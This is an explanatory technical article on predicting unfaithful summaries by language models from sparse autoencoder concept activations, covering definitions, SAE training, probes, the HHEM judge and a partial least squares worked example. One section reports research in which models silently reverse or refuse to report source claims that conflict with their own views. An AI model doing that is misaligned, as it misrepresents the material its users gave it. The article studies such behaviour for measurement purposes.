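# Predicting confabulation in language models from sparse autoencoder concept activations

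## Confabulation, faithfulness and sparse autoencoders

A large language model confabulates when it produces fluent text that its source or the facts do not support. For example, it may add a date that is missing from the news article it is summarising, or name the wrong prizewinner when it answers a question without a source document. Because the text reads well, readers have no reason to doubt it unless they check it.

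Most methods for catching such errors use only the model's output. They compare it with a document, or ask the model the same question several times. Another approach examines the numbers a model computes while it reads or writes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts these numbers into a short list of "concepts", each with a strength. If certain concepts tend to be active before a model confabulates, a simple statistical model could use them to warn of it. How good the warning is depends on how one defines confabulation and what one compares the concepts with.

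### One phenomenon, several names

Most papers use the term "hallucination". The standard definition, from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), is generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The word came from computer vision, where it had a more positive sense, such as filling in detail to sharpen an image. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts how its meaning then changed in language research. In machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers widened it to any passage that the input document does not support. Once models began to answer questions without documents, it came to cover factual errors in general.

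"Confabulation" is a clinical term for the false statements that some patients with brain damage make to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the term in 2024 for its list of risks from generative AI. Its definition covers confident falsehoods and outputs that diverge from the prompt or other input, and NIST treats "hallucination" as the colloquial word. Researchers have mostly not adopted NIST's term. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses "hallucination" throughout and mentions confabulation only as an analogy with human memory.

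*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the clinical term "confabulation" for a much narrower class of errors: answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In the paper's example, a model is asked about the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. A model that repeats a popular misconception every time does not confabulate in this sense.

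In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define confabulation in almost the opposite way, as a confident error that persists through every rephrasing, instruction and decoding setting they try. If any of these recovers the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". A wrong answer on Sotorasib would be a semantic illusion, since another sample gets it right. Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both papers, which suggests how unsettled the vocabulary is. Kim and colleagues also audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. NIST's broad sense best fits experiments that give a model a source text, because these experiments score whether the source supports the output and don't check whether the same error would recur.

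### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is the agreement of an output with the source text that the model received, whether or not that source is true. Factuality is its agreement with the world, whatever the source says. An invented news item shows how the two come apart:

> The council of Harwick voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. The bridge opened in 1932.

Suppose that the reporter swapped two digits and the bridge really opened in 1923, and that everything else in the item is correct.

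| Summary | Faithful to the item? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Harwick will close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. | Yes | Yes |
| Harwick will close its bridge of 1932 for repairs. | Yes | No |
| Harwick will close its bridge of 1923 for repairs. | No | Yes |
| Harwick will demolish the Mill Street bridge. | No | No |

The summary with the date 1932 copies the reporter's mistake, and a reader who has only the item could not fault it. The summary with 1923 is harder to classify, because a model could produce that date by luck or because its training data contained it. A model's stored knowledge, which many papers call parametric knowledge, is what it can state from training, without a source in its prompt. This is hard to measure because, as Kim and colleagues point out, an outsider cannot distinguish a fact the model never learned from one it holds but fails to retrieve. They therefore count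 a fact as accessible if some equivalent phrasing of the question gets the model to state it.

Models do sometimes add details that are true but unsupported by the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe an article about a London mayoral race that does not give the year. One model's summary and the journalist's own summary both correctly added "2016". They argued that such additions are acceptable when they improve the summary, though Ji and colleagues report that tolerance for them in summarisation is generally very low. Trained annotators in Maynez and colleagues' study checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained unsupported material, and over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. Summaries like the one with 1923 were therefore rare on those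 systems. However, the share of true additions was highest for the pretrained models, and current models store far more knowledge, so the 90% figure probably does not apply to them.

Whether an output counts as a hallucination can depend on which of the two standards is used. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, followed by a question about where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might mark this as a hallucination, while someone who works on open-domain question answering might accept it. Liu and colleagues propose specifying in advance which reference each claim will be checked against. For summaries, that reference is normally the source document alone. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) tested SAE concepts on summaries by Google's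 small open model Gemma 2B. They follow this convention and note that their score does not measure factual correctness, so the summary with 1932 passes by their standard and the one with 1923 fails.

Faithfulness also has a practical advantage over factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes in its review of definitions that checking faithfulness requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use, not an outside authority on the world. A factuality test is also always partly a test of memory, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) describes factuality benchmarks as assessments of parametric knowledge. A concept that predicted factual errors might therefore merely mark subjects on which the model had little training data.

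### From activations to concepts

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. At every layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, a second block processes the result, and each block adds its output to the vector. This vector is called the residual stream. In Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 numbers per token and passes through 32 layers.

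SAE research rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space. The model can use many more directions than the space has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at once. The SAE has to find these directions without a list of concepts to look for. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses that the method needs only unlabelled activations, which researchers collect by running text through the model.

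Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, write the SAE in two steps:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

Here x is the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer. The encoder W has one row per concept. Each row computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and b adds an offset to each sum. The ReLU function then replaces every negative result with zero, which gives z, the list of concept activations. The decoder D multiplies each activation by that concept's direction, a vector of length one, and adds up the results to give x̂, an approximation of x. Some versions also add a constant vector at this stage. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 concepts, 16 times the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

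Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise a loss with two terms, while the language model itself stays fixed:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the concept activations times a constant λ that the researcher picks. If the directions weren't fixed at unit length, training could lower this penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match, without reducing the number of active concepts.

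A toy case with three dimensions and four concepts shows the two terms at work. Let the vector for the token "bridge" in the Harwick item be x = (2.0, 1.9, 2.3), and let the four directions be

- concept 1: (1, 0, 0)
- concept 2: (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- concept 3: (0, 1, 0)
- concept 4: (0, 0, 1)

Suppose the encoder's sums are 2, 3, −0.6 and −0.2. The ReLU sets the last two to zero, so z = (2, 3, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0, 1.8, 2.4), which misses x by 0.1 in two places, a squared error of 0.02. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss is 0.52. Concepts 1, 3 and 4, with activations 2, 1.9 and 2.3, would rebuild x exactly, but the penalty, and so the loss, would be 0.62. Training therefore pushes the SAE towards the slightly inexact version with two concepts. With λ = 0.01, the losses are 0.07 for two concepts and 0.062 for three, so training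 pushes it towards the exact version instead. The number of concepts an SAE finds in a text therefore depends partly on the language model and partly on the choice of λ.

The L0 is the number of concepts with non-zero activation, here 2. Training cannot minimise it directly because a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the L1 penalty is used instead. In real SAEs the L0 is tiny compared with the size of the dictionary. Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 24,576 concepts on Pythia-160m, a small research model, and found that the mean L0 on ordinary text ranged from 11 to 68 across layers. Those SAEs captured between 70% and 92% of the variance in the residual stream, depending on the layer. The reconstruction misses the rest, so anyone who works with concepts alone may lose something the model uses.

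An article of 500 tokens gives 500 lists of concept activations, but most simple predictors take one list of fixed length. The usual solution is max pooling, which keeps each concept's highest activation over all tokens. If concept 2 has an activation of 0 on "council", 3 on "bridge" and 1.5 on "repairs", its pooled value is 3. Max pooling discards where the concept was active, how often, and whether another concept was active at the same token. The pooled values also carry some information about length, since a longer text gives every concept more chances to reach a high value.

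### What a concept label means

Training produces concepts as numbered directions without names. To name a concept, researchers look for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) also describes intervening along the concept's decoder direction and observing the effect. A label based on the top examples is a guess about what strong activations mean. Weak activations may mean something else, and the concept may have no influence on the output. Some concepts don't have the kind of meaning researchers expect. In an early layer of an image model, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found a concept that reflected position, activating on the last patch of each row.

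The dictionary is also not unique. Suresh and colleagues, in *At the Edge of Understanding*, cite evidence that two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings but different random starting weights learn different concepts, although each set of concepts spans much the same space. This is a reason to doubt any claim that "the model has a concept for X". A prediction from thousands of concepts at once is less affected by this problem, since it does not need any one of them to be real or correctly named.

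### Probes and their scores

A probe is a simple supervised model that predicts a label, such as "unfaithful", from internal activations. A dense probe uses the raw residual stream, while an SAE probe uses concept activations. Researchers disagree about whether using an SAE adds anything over a dense probe.

A probe with far more inputs than training examples can overfit. The Gemma 2B experiment had 16,384 concepts and only 1,006 articles, so a probe could reproduce its training labels nearly perfectly without learning anything useful. Researchers guard against this with cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, train the probe on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. All ten parts still come from the same collection, so a good result does not show that the probe works out of distribution, on data unlike its training data.

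R² measures how well a probe predicts a numerical label, such as a degree of unfaithfulness from 0 to 1. It is the fraction by which the probe's squared error is lower than the error from always guessing the average label. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0, and the score can be negative on unseen data. AUROC applies to yes-or-no labels. It is the probability that the probe ranks a random unfaithful output above a random faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

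Farquhar and colleagues used a dense probe as a baseline. The probe was a logistic regression on the model's final hidden state that predicted whether an answer was correct, and it averaged an AUROC of 0.687 across 30 combinations of task and model. Their own method, which samples ten answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, reached 0.790 without any labelled examples. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

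### Before the answer and during it

Papers use "predicting confabulation" for two different tasks. Some probes use only activations from the prompt, before the model has generated any text, which is prediction in the ordinary sense. Others use activations from the answer tokens, which is better called detection.

Prediction is the more useful of the two if it works, because a system could fetch a better source or decline the task before the model writes anything false. The Gemma 2B experiment is an example of prediction, and *At the Edge of Understanding* likewise aims to flag unusual inputs before the model begins its response. But a prompt determines the output only when the model always picks its most likely next token, as Gemma 2B did in that experiment. With random sampling, the same Sotorasib question produces both right and wrong answers, and a method that uses only the prompt cannot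 predict which the model will give. At best it can estimate how often the model will fail, and it may do so by recognising the kinds of text the model handles badly.

A detector can use the confabulated words themselves, which should make its task easier than a predictor's. It can also locate the confabulation within the answer. Some text-only detectors already do this. For example, LettuceDetect, which *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* builds on, marks individual tokens of an answer as unfaithful. However, a detector can give a warning only after the words have been generated. If it scores a higher AUROC than a predictor, that isn't by itself evidence that it uses better concepts, because it had access to the answer.

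## Measuring faithfulness without measuring what the model knows

To train a probe for confabulation, researchers need a faithfulness score for each output. For the Gemma 2B experiment, Suresh and colleagues took their scores from a public test by Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Vectara uses the test to rank models by how often their summaries contain material the source does not support.

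The experiment used 1,006 passages from Vectara's collection. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) lists the BBC, CNN, Wikipedia and the Daily Mail among the collection's sources and reports a median length of about 217 words. A quarter of the passages have about 42 words or fewer.

Every model gets the same prompt, which describes it as a chat bot that answers questions using data and includes the instruction "You must stick to the answers provided solely by the text in the passage". The prompt then requests a concise summary of the core information and gives the passage. The temperature is 0, so each passage yields one repeatable summary. A judge model, HHEM-2.1 (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), compares the summary with the passage and returns a number between 0 and 1. Suresh and colleagues trained a probe to predict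 this number from concepts active in the passage, with some success.

Gemma 2B suits this purpose because its summaries are often unfaithful. Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard* page, a copy of Vectara's documentation from August 2025, lists a hallucination rate of 27.8% for the closely related Gemma 1.1 2B, compared with 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. At GPT-4o's rate, 1,006 passages would give about 15 unfaithful summaries, too few to train a probe on.

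### Closed-book questions

The alternative to a summarisation test is a closed-book question set, in which the model gets a question and no document. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and TruthfulQA of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. A model might answer 1950 when asked what year Harwick's Mill Street bridge opened. Without a document, the error may show only that the date was missing from its training data. If the prompt includes the news item with the date 1932, missing training data no longer explains the error, because the model had the date and did not use it.

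Vectara gives a similar reason for its choice of task. According to the documentation that Ecosyste.ms copied, nobody can identify hallucinations in answers to arbitrary questions, because nobody knows exactly what data each model was trained on. A judge that could check any answer without a source would also have to be about as large as the models it judged, while a much smaller judge can check an answer against a source.

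The choice matters even more for a probe than for a leaderboard, because a probe could score well on closed-book questions by recognising obscure topics. This could explain the results Suresh and colleagues got when they also ran their probe on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. A correct answer in unexpected words can also be labelled a hallucination in these sets, because the TriviaQA test accepts only an exact match with the reference answer and the TruthfulQA generation test measures word overlap with reference answers.

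### How stored knowledge still affects the score

The model doesn't need stored knowledge to summarise a source text, but it still has that knowledge. Most of Vectara's original passages are news articles that were online for years, so Gemma 2B probably saw many of them, or other reports of the same events, during training. If it summarises familiar stories more accurately, a probe could predict faithfulness from concepts that mark familiarity. A detail that the model recalls from training also counts as faithful if the passage contains it, so the score can't show whether the detail came from the passage or from memory.

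Knowledge can also lower the score when a model adds true facts that the source doesn't support, like the date 1923 in the Harwick example. Vectara calls such additions "factual but hallucinated" and gives the example of the source "The capital of France is Berlin" with the summary "The capital of France is Paris". HHEM gives this pair a raw score of 0.011, where 1 means full support. The low score is correct as a measure of faithfulness, but the error has a different cause from an invented date.

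One of Gemma 2B's summaries, reproduced in the appendix to Suresh and colleagues' paper, shows how hard the two causes are to separate. It summarizes an article about the football manager Arsène Wenger and says that Gareth Southgate had been appointed England manager, when he was only the interim manager at the time. Southgate later got the permanent job, so the model may have recalled this from training, but careless reading would produce the same sentence. The summary also describes Thomas Tuchel, a manager the article never mentioned, as a midfielder, which can't be a true fact from memory. HHEM gives the whole summary a single score, so both errors contribute to one label.

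FaithBench, a set of human annotations on Vectara's articles, gives some idea of how often true additions occur. It covers ten models' summaries of each of 75 articles. The annotators marked unsupported or contradictory material as "Unwanted", material that was absent from the article but supported by world knowledge as "Benign", and unclear cases as "Questionable". Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that a majority of its annotators supported. Of the 750 summaries, 396 were Unwanted, 67 Questionable, 84 Benign and 203 fully consistent. FaithBench selected articles on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the 11% that were Benign is not an estimate for ordinary news, but it does suggest that true additions are common enough to affect a probe's labels.

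Automatic judges are bad at separating benign cases from the rest. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, which prompts a large language model with human annotations of other summaries of the same article. With three possible labels (consistent, benign and unwanted), it labelled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries correctly. It labelled 51 consistent and 23 unwanted.

### Swapped names and counterfactual claims

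An experimenter can test whether a model is answering from the source or from memory by giving it a source that contradicts its memory. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues did this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) by replacing the answer in a passage with another name. FaithEval, a benchmark from 2024, includes passages that support a counterfactual answer.

An experimenter starts with a true sentence, such as "Albert Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the photoelectric effect." The experimenter replaces Einstein with Lise Meitner, a physicist who never won a Nobel Prize, and asks the model for a summary.

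| Who won, according to the summary | Faithful? | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Lise Meitner | Yes | The model followed the passage where its memory disagreed |
| Albert Einstein | No | Stored knowledge replaced the passage |
| Max Planck | No | The error came neither from the passage nor from a correct memory |
| Lise Meitner, with a separate note that Einstein really won | Usually counted as yes | The model used both and kept them apart |
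| A physicist | Yes | Nothing about the conflict, because the summary avoids it |

These readings depend on two controls. The experimenter has to ask the model who won the prize without showing it any passage, because "Lise Meitner" is weak evidence of faithfulness if the model never learned about Einstein's prize. The experimenter also has to have the model summarize the original passage, because if it names Planck there as well, the swap did not cause the error.

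Swapped passages have a drawback for studying concepts because they contradict themselves unless the experimenter also edits every other clue to Einstein, such as a mention of relativity. The contradictions may activate concepts that respond to contradictions or to false statements, and a probe trained on a mix of edited and unedited passages could learn to recognise the editing. Such a probe might score very well on those passages but be useless on ordinary news.

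Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, add a design that controls for much of this. They wrote 940 pairs of invented documents, each of which presents a claim as the finding of a large study. The two documents in a pair share a template and differ only in the claim. The "confirming" version has a claim that the model should agree with, and the "opposing" version has one that conflicts with it. Some claims are plain facts or mathematics, others touch on safety topics such as health misinformation, and a third group covers subjective questions on which the model should have no firm belief. A judge model decides whether each summary reports the claim as written. The result for each model is

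FaithGap = faithful share on confirming documents − faithful share on opposing documents

If a model summarises badly in general, it is faithful less often on both confirming and opposing documents, and the gap may stay near zero. A positive gap means that the model's faithfulness depends on whether it agrees with the source, which an ordinary news test cannot measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful on 99% of confirming documents and 66.7% of opposing ones, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. Every model tested had a positive gap, and the smallest was 3.8 points.

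The gap depended heavily on the topic. When Zahraei and colleagues asked for a one-sentence answer instead of a summary, the gap across 19 versions of open models averaged 30.6 points for safety topics, 9.5 for facts and mathematics, and 0.5 for subjective questions. Conflicts over simple facts, the most likely kind in a news summary, therefore had a much smaller effect than conflicts over safety.

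Some of the unfaithfulness that Zahraei and colleagues measure is not confabulation, because they also count refusals and added hedges. Vectara, by contrast, leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate. On safety topics, Claude Sonnet refused in 46.6% of cases and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. One version of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, had an overall gap of 31.2 points, almost the same as Claude Sonnet's, but it silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of cases on safety topics. Zahraei and colleagues distinguish these reversals from hallucination, which they define as inventing content that is absent from the source. Under NIST's broader definition, a silent reversal is clearly a confabulation because the source states the opposite.

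The invented documents also seem to overstate how often the most serious failures happen. In a second test with 328 real posts of health misinformation, Zahraei and colleagues found only 2 silent reversals in 4,592 responses. Models mostly softened the posts' claims. The posts were written informally, and Zahraei and colleagues suggest that their less forceful tone made a reversal less likely.

Their results are also relevant to Vectara's prompt. Adding an explicit instruction to be faithful raised the overall scores by a median of 8.8 points, but 5 of 15 models got worse. So telling a model to stick to the passage doesn't guarantee that it will leave out its own knowledge.

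Paired documents are useful for work on internal activations because the two texts are nearly identical. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, Zahraei and colleagues found that the difference between the activations for opposing and confirming versions lay almost entirely along one direction at layer 30. When they removed the component along this direction, 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries became faithful. The test used only 30 documents, all on safety topics, so it is weak evidence about errors in ordinary summaries.

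### Invented and recent documents

If every person, place and event in a document is invented, as in the Harwick item, the model has no facts about them to recall. Any specific detail it adds is a confabulation, and the "factual but hallucinated" category is almost empty. The model can still use general knowledge, for example to guess that a bridge crosses a river. Invented texts may be simpler and more uniform than real ones, so a probe that works on them could fail on news.

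Documents newer than the model provide real prose that it cannot have seen. Gemma 2B came out in February 2024, so any article published since then would qualify. The model's background knowledge can still cause errors, but these errors are informative. If a recent article names a new minister and the summary names the predecessor, the article works as a swapped-entity test without any editing. The articles lose their advantage for any newer model that has trained on them.

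Neither design requires a new method for extracting concepts. Researchers could apply Suresh and colleagues' probe unchanged to summaries of articles published after February 2024. If it predicted unfaithfulness as well on those summaries as on the old passages, familiarity with particular articles would be unlikely to explain its success.

### The HHEM judge

Better documents do not help if the judge scores the summaries wrongly. Suresh and colleagues cite HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version of HHEM-2.1. Vectara made it by fine-tuning Flan-T5-base, a small language model from Google. It has about 110 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as Gemma 2B. Its input contains the passage as a "premise", the summary as a "hypothesis", and an instruction to determine whether the hypothesis is true given the premise. The model has two outputs, "hallucinated" and "consistent", and the score is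 the value for "consistent".

A raw score of 0 therefore means no support, and 1 means full support. Suresh and colleagues' hallucination score runs the other way, from 0 for faithful to 1 for unfaithful. Their paper presents this as HHEM's own scale, but the examples in it only make sense if they reversed the raw score:

hallucination score = 1 − raw HHEM score

The Berlin and Paris pair would get 1 − 0.011 = 0.989. If someone repeats the experiment with raw scores and skips this conversion, concepts that predict confabulation will appear to predict faithfulness.

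Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. In Vectara's demonstration, the statement "I am in United States" gets a raw score of only 0.647, though the source, "I am in California", fully supports it. The hallucination score would be 0.353. This number reflects the classifier's confidence about the whole summary, so it does not measure the share of the text that is unsupported. A probe that predicts it exactly would reproduce HHEM's uncertainty as well as its classifications.

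HHEM can also give a high hallucination score to a summary that is merely vague. When Gemma 2B summarized an article about Jak Trueman, a 15-year-old with a rare blood cancer, it left out the illness and wrote that his story was a reminder that "it is important to stay positive and never give up hope". In a later run, Suresh and colleagues obtained a detailed summary whose hallucination score was 0.74 lower, so the vague one must have scored at least 0.74. The faults they list in the vague summary, the missing illness and a lack of core facts, are both omissions. The high score may have been justified, since the article perhaps didn't contain the moral. But a probe trained on such labels would partly learn to predict which articles lead Gemma 2B to write platitudes.

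Refusals cause a different problem, since they make no claim about the passage that a judge could check. Tamber and colleagues explain that Vectara tracks refusals by counting replies of five words or fewer. Suresh and colleagues seem to have kept all 1,006 replies, but this probably made little difference, because Vectara's August 2025 table gives Gemma 1.1 2B an answer rate of 100%.

A more serious problem is that HHEM agreed poorly with people on FaithBench. Tamber and colleagues measured agreement by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries that the judge passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.6% when they compared only Unwanted with consistent summaries, and guessing would score 50%. Together with its F1 score, another accuracy measure, this result implies that it flagged fewer than one in ten of the Unwanted summaries.

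Tamber and colleagues warn that this result may understate HHEM's accuracy, because FaithBench's articles were selected using disagreements among detectors that included HHEM. When they used another model to split each summary into claims and had HHEM score every claim, its balanced accuracy rose to 66.7%. This suggests that HHEM can easily miss one invented detail when it scores a whole summary at once, although some of the improvement may come from avoiding the selection effect. Across four datasets, splitting raised average balanced accuracy only from 65.8% to 67.1%.

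### Human-labelled alternatives

Two other datasets have human labels, and their texts were not selected to be hard for HHEM. RAGTruth covers summaries of news, answers to questions about retrieved passages, and short overviews written from structured data. The responses came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, several sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and human annotators marked the unsupported words in each. TofuEval covers summaries of dialogue from media interviews and council meetings, each focused on a given topic. Models including GPT-3.5 and Vicuna wrote the summaries, and annotators labelled them sentence by sentence.

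The two sets also contain different kinds of error. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, a company article comparing its free and commercial judges, describes the errors in RAGTruth as mostly clear factual mistakes or baseless additions. TofuEval has subtler ones, such as a shift in meaning, a statement attributed to the wrong person or thing, or an opinion reported as fact. A probe that does well on RAGTruth may therefore miss the subtler errors in TofuEval.

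Tamber and colleagues tested HHEM on summaries from both sets and from AggreFact, which contains summaries by older models such as BART and T5. The table compares HHEM with GPT-4o, which judged the summaries using the prompt that gave the best average result.

| Human-labelled summaries | HHEM-2.1-Open, balanced accuracy | GPT-4o, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, older models | 76.6% | 80.4% |
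| TofuEval, council meetings | 69.4% | 81.6% |
| RAGTruth, news | 64.4% | 85.1% |
| FaithBench | 52.6% | 62.5% |

The RAGTruth figure is the most worrying for the Gemma 2B experiment, because it also comes from news summaries and HHEM-2.1-Open was even trained on other RAGTruth examples. According to Vectara, about 76% of the summaries it flagged there were unfaithful, but it caught only 32% of all the unfaithful ones. Vectara's comparison of its two judges found a similar problem at every article length, with at least half of the unfaithful summaries getting a raw score of 0.643 or more, well above the passing threshold of 0.5. Vectara has a commercial interest in making the free version look weak, but Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work for Vectara, reported similarly low accuracy when they compared it with other firms' models.

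If HHEM missed errors at random, it would mainly add noise to Gemma 2B's scores and make a probe look worse than it is. Systematic mistakes are more harmful because the probe could learn to predict them. The length of the source text might cause such mistakes. On TofuEval's interviews, HHEM's balanced accuracy fell from 71.6% to 62.6% when the source was longer than 4,608 characters, but on the council meetings it rose from 63.4% to 78.6%. Most of Vectara's original passages are much shorter than this, so length probably had little effect on the Gemma 2B experiment.

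HHEM may also be more accurate on Gemma 2B than on the models in RAGTruth. A small model makes cruder errors, and "Thomas Tuchel is a midfielder" should be easier to catch than a slight change of emphasis by GPT-4. We can't check this with any of these datasets, because their labels are for other models' outputs. Human labels for a few hundred of Gemma 2B's summaries would show how far to trust HHEM's scores on that model. Researchers who want to use RAGTruth's labels directly have to use one of its open models, such as Llama 2 or Mistral 7B, and run that model on its own responses to obtain activations.

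### The leaderboard in 2026

Vectara has since replaced most parts of the test. In late 2025, it introduced a collection of more than 7,700 articles, divided about equally between simple and complex texts. They cover law, medicine, finance and technology as well as news, and the longest have 32,000 tokens. In the new prompt, Vectara tells the model not to infer anything or use its internal knowledge, limits the summary to 20% of the original's length, and supplies a fixed sentence for refusals. The judge is now HHEM-2.3, a commercial model that detected at least 76% of the unfaithful RAGTruth summaries in Vectara's own comparison.

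Hallucination rates are much higher on the new leaderboard. GPT-5 had a rate of 1.4% at its high reasoning setting in August 2025 and above 10% at the relaunch, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose only from 2.9% to 3.3%. Longer and harder articles explain part of the rise, since rates were higher for both long and complex articles within the new collection, where the judge is the same throughout. The stricter judge may also explain some of it.

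According to the software agency DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* entry, the project was last updated on 11 May 2026, and Vectara keeps the articles private so that developers cannot tune their models to them. This prevents developers from training models on the test itself, but not on any public texts from which Vectara took the articles. It also prevents other researchers from running the articles through an open model and recording its concept activations. They can still repeat the Gemma 2B experiment with the older passages and the free judge HHEM-2.1-Open, or apply that judge to newer articles of their own.

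## Predicting unfaithful summaries from the source text in Gemma 2B

Suresh and colleagues presented the Gemma 2B experiment at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. They tested whether the concepts that are active while the model reads a passage predict how unfaithful its summary will be. The procedure has five steps:

1. Gemma 2B-IT, the version of the model that Google trained to follow instructions, receives Vectara's prompt with one of the 1,006 passages and writes a summary.
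2. HHEM-2.1 gives the summary its hallucination score, from 0 (faithful) to 1 (unfaithful).
3. The researchers take the residual stream for each token of the passage at layers 1, 7, 11, 13 and 18. At each of these layers, a publicly available SAE converts every token's vector into 16,384 concept activations.
4. Max pooling turns the passage into one list of 16,384 numbers per layer.
5. A partial least squares (PLS) regression with four components learns to predict the hallucination score from this list. Each layer gets its own regression, and ten-fold cross-validation tests it on passages outside its training data.

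The probe never receives any part of the summary, and the instruction in the prompt is always the same, so two passages can get different predictions only because their texts differ.

### Partial least squares

A standard linear regression would predict the score as a weighted sum of the concept activations, with one coefficient per concept. With 16,384 coefficients and only about 905 training passages in each round of cross-validation, it would overfit badly. Keeping only the concepts that correlate with the score doesn't solve the problem, because about 800 concepts would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance even if none were related to the score.

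PLS combines the concepts into a few weighted sums, or components, and uses only these to predict the score. Concepts that vary together with the score get the largest weights. Principal component regression, an older related method, also reduces the predictors to a few components, but it chooses those that capture the largest differences between passages, regardless of score. *Cross decomposition*, a documentation page for the software library scikit-learn, warns that this can discard a predictor that varies little but matters for the target. In a news collection, for example, the largest difference might be between sports and political reports, and that difference might be unrelated to faithfulness.

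PLS also works when predictors are correlated. SAE concepts often are, since concepts for football, managers and transfers will tend to be active in the same articles. Geneticists have a similar problem, with far more genes than samples, so *Comparing statistical learning methods for complex trait prediction from gene expression* includes PLS among its methods.

Let X be a table of concept activations with one row per passage, and let y be the list of hallucination scores, both after subtracting the averages. One component then takes four calculations:

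w = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖

t = Xw

q = tᵀy / tᵀt

prediction = average score + q × t

The vector w contains one weight per concept, proportional to the covariance between that concept and the score. Dividing by ‖Xᵀy‖ gives w a length of one. The list t contains each passage's value on the component, and q is the slope of the score against that value.

### One component by hand

Suppose that there are only four passages and two concepts, A and B. The last two columns are the results of the calculation.

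| Passage | Concept A | Concept B | Hallucination score | Component t | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | −1.65 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.31 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.65 | 0.73 |

The averages are 1.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.4 for the score. Subtracting them gives

- A: −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5
- B: 1, −1, 1, −1
- score: −0.3, −0.2, 0.2, 0.3

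To get the weight for A, we multiply its centred values by the centred scores and add the products, which gives 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.45 = 1.1. For B, the sum is −0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.2. Dividing the vector (1.1, −0.2) by its length, about 1.118, gives weights of about 0.98 and −0.18.

Passage 1 then has t = 0.98 × (−1.5) − 0.18 × 1 = −1.65. The slope q is 1.118 / 5.67, or about 0.197, where 5.67 is the sum of the squared values of t. The prediction for passage 1 is 0.4 + 0.197 × (−1.65), or about 0.07. The four predictions put the passages in the right order, and their R² is 0.85.

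To find a second component, PLS subtracts from each concept the part that t already accounts for and repeats the calculation on what remains. The second component makes all four predictions exact, because the scores happen to equal 0.25A + 0.075B − 0.05. With so few passages, this perfect fit is weak evidence that two components would predict new passages better than one. For a fifth passage with A = 2 and B = 0, one component predicts 0.53 and two predict 0.45, and we would need the passage's actual score to know which is closer. Cross-validation compares the actual score of every passage in the collection with a prediction from a model fitted without that passage.

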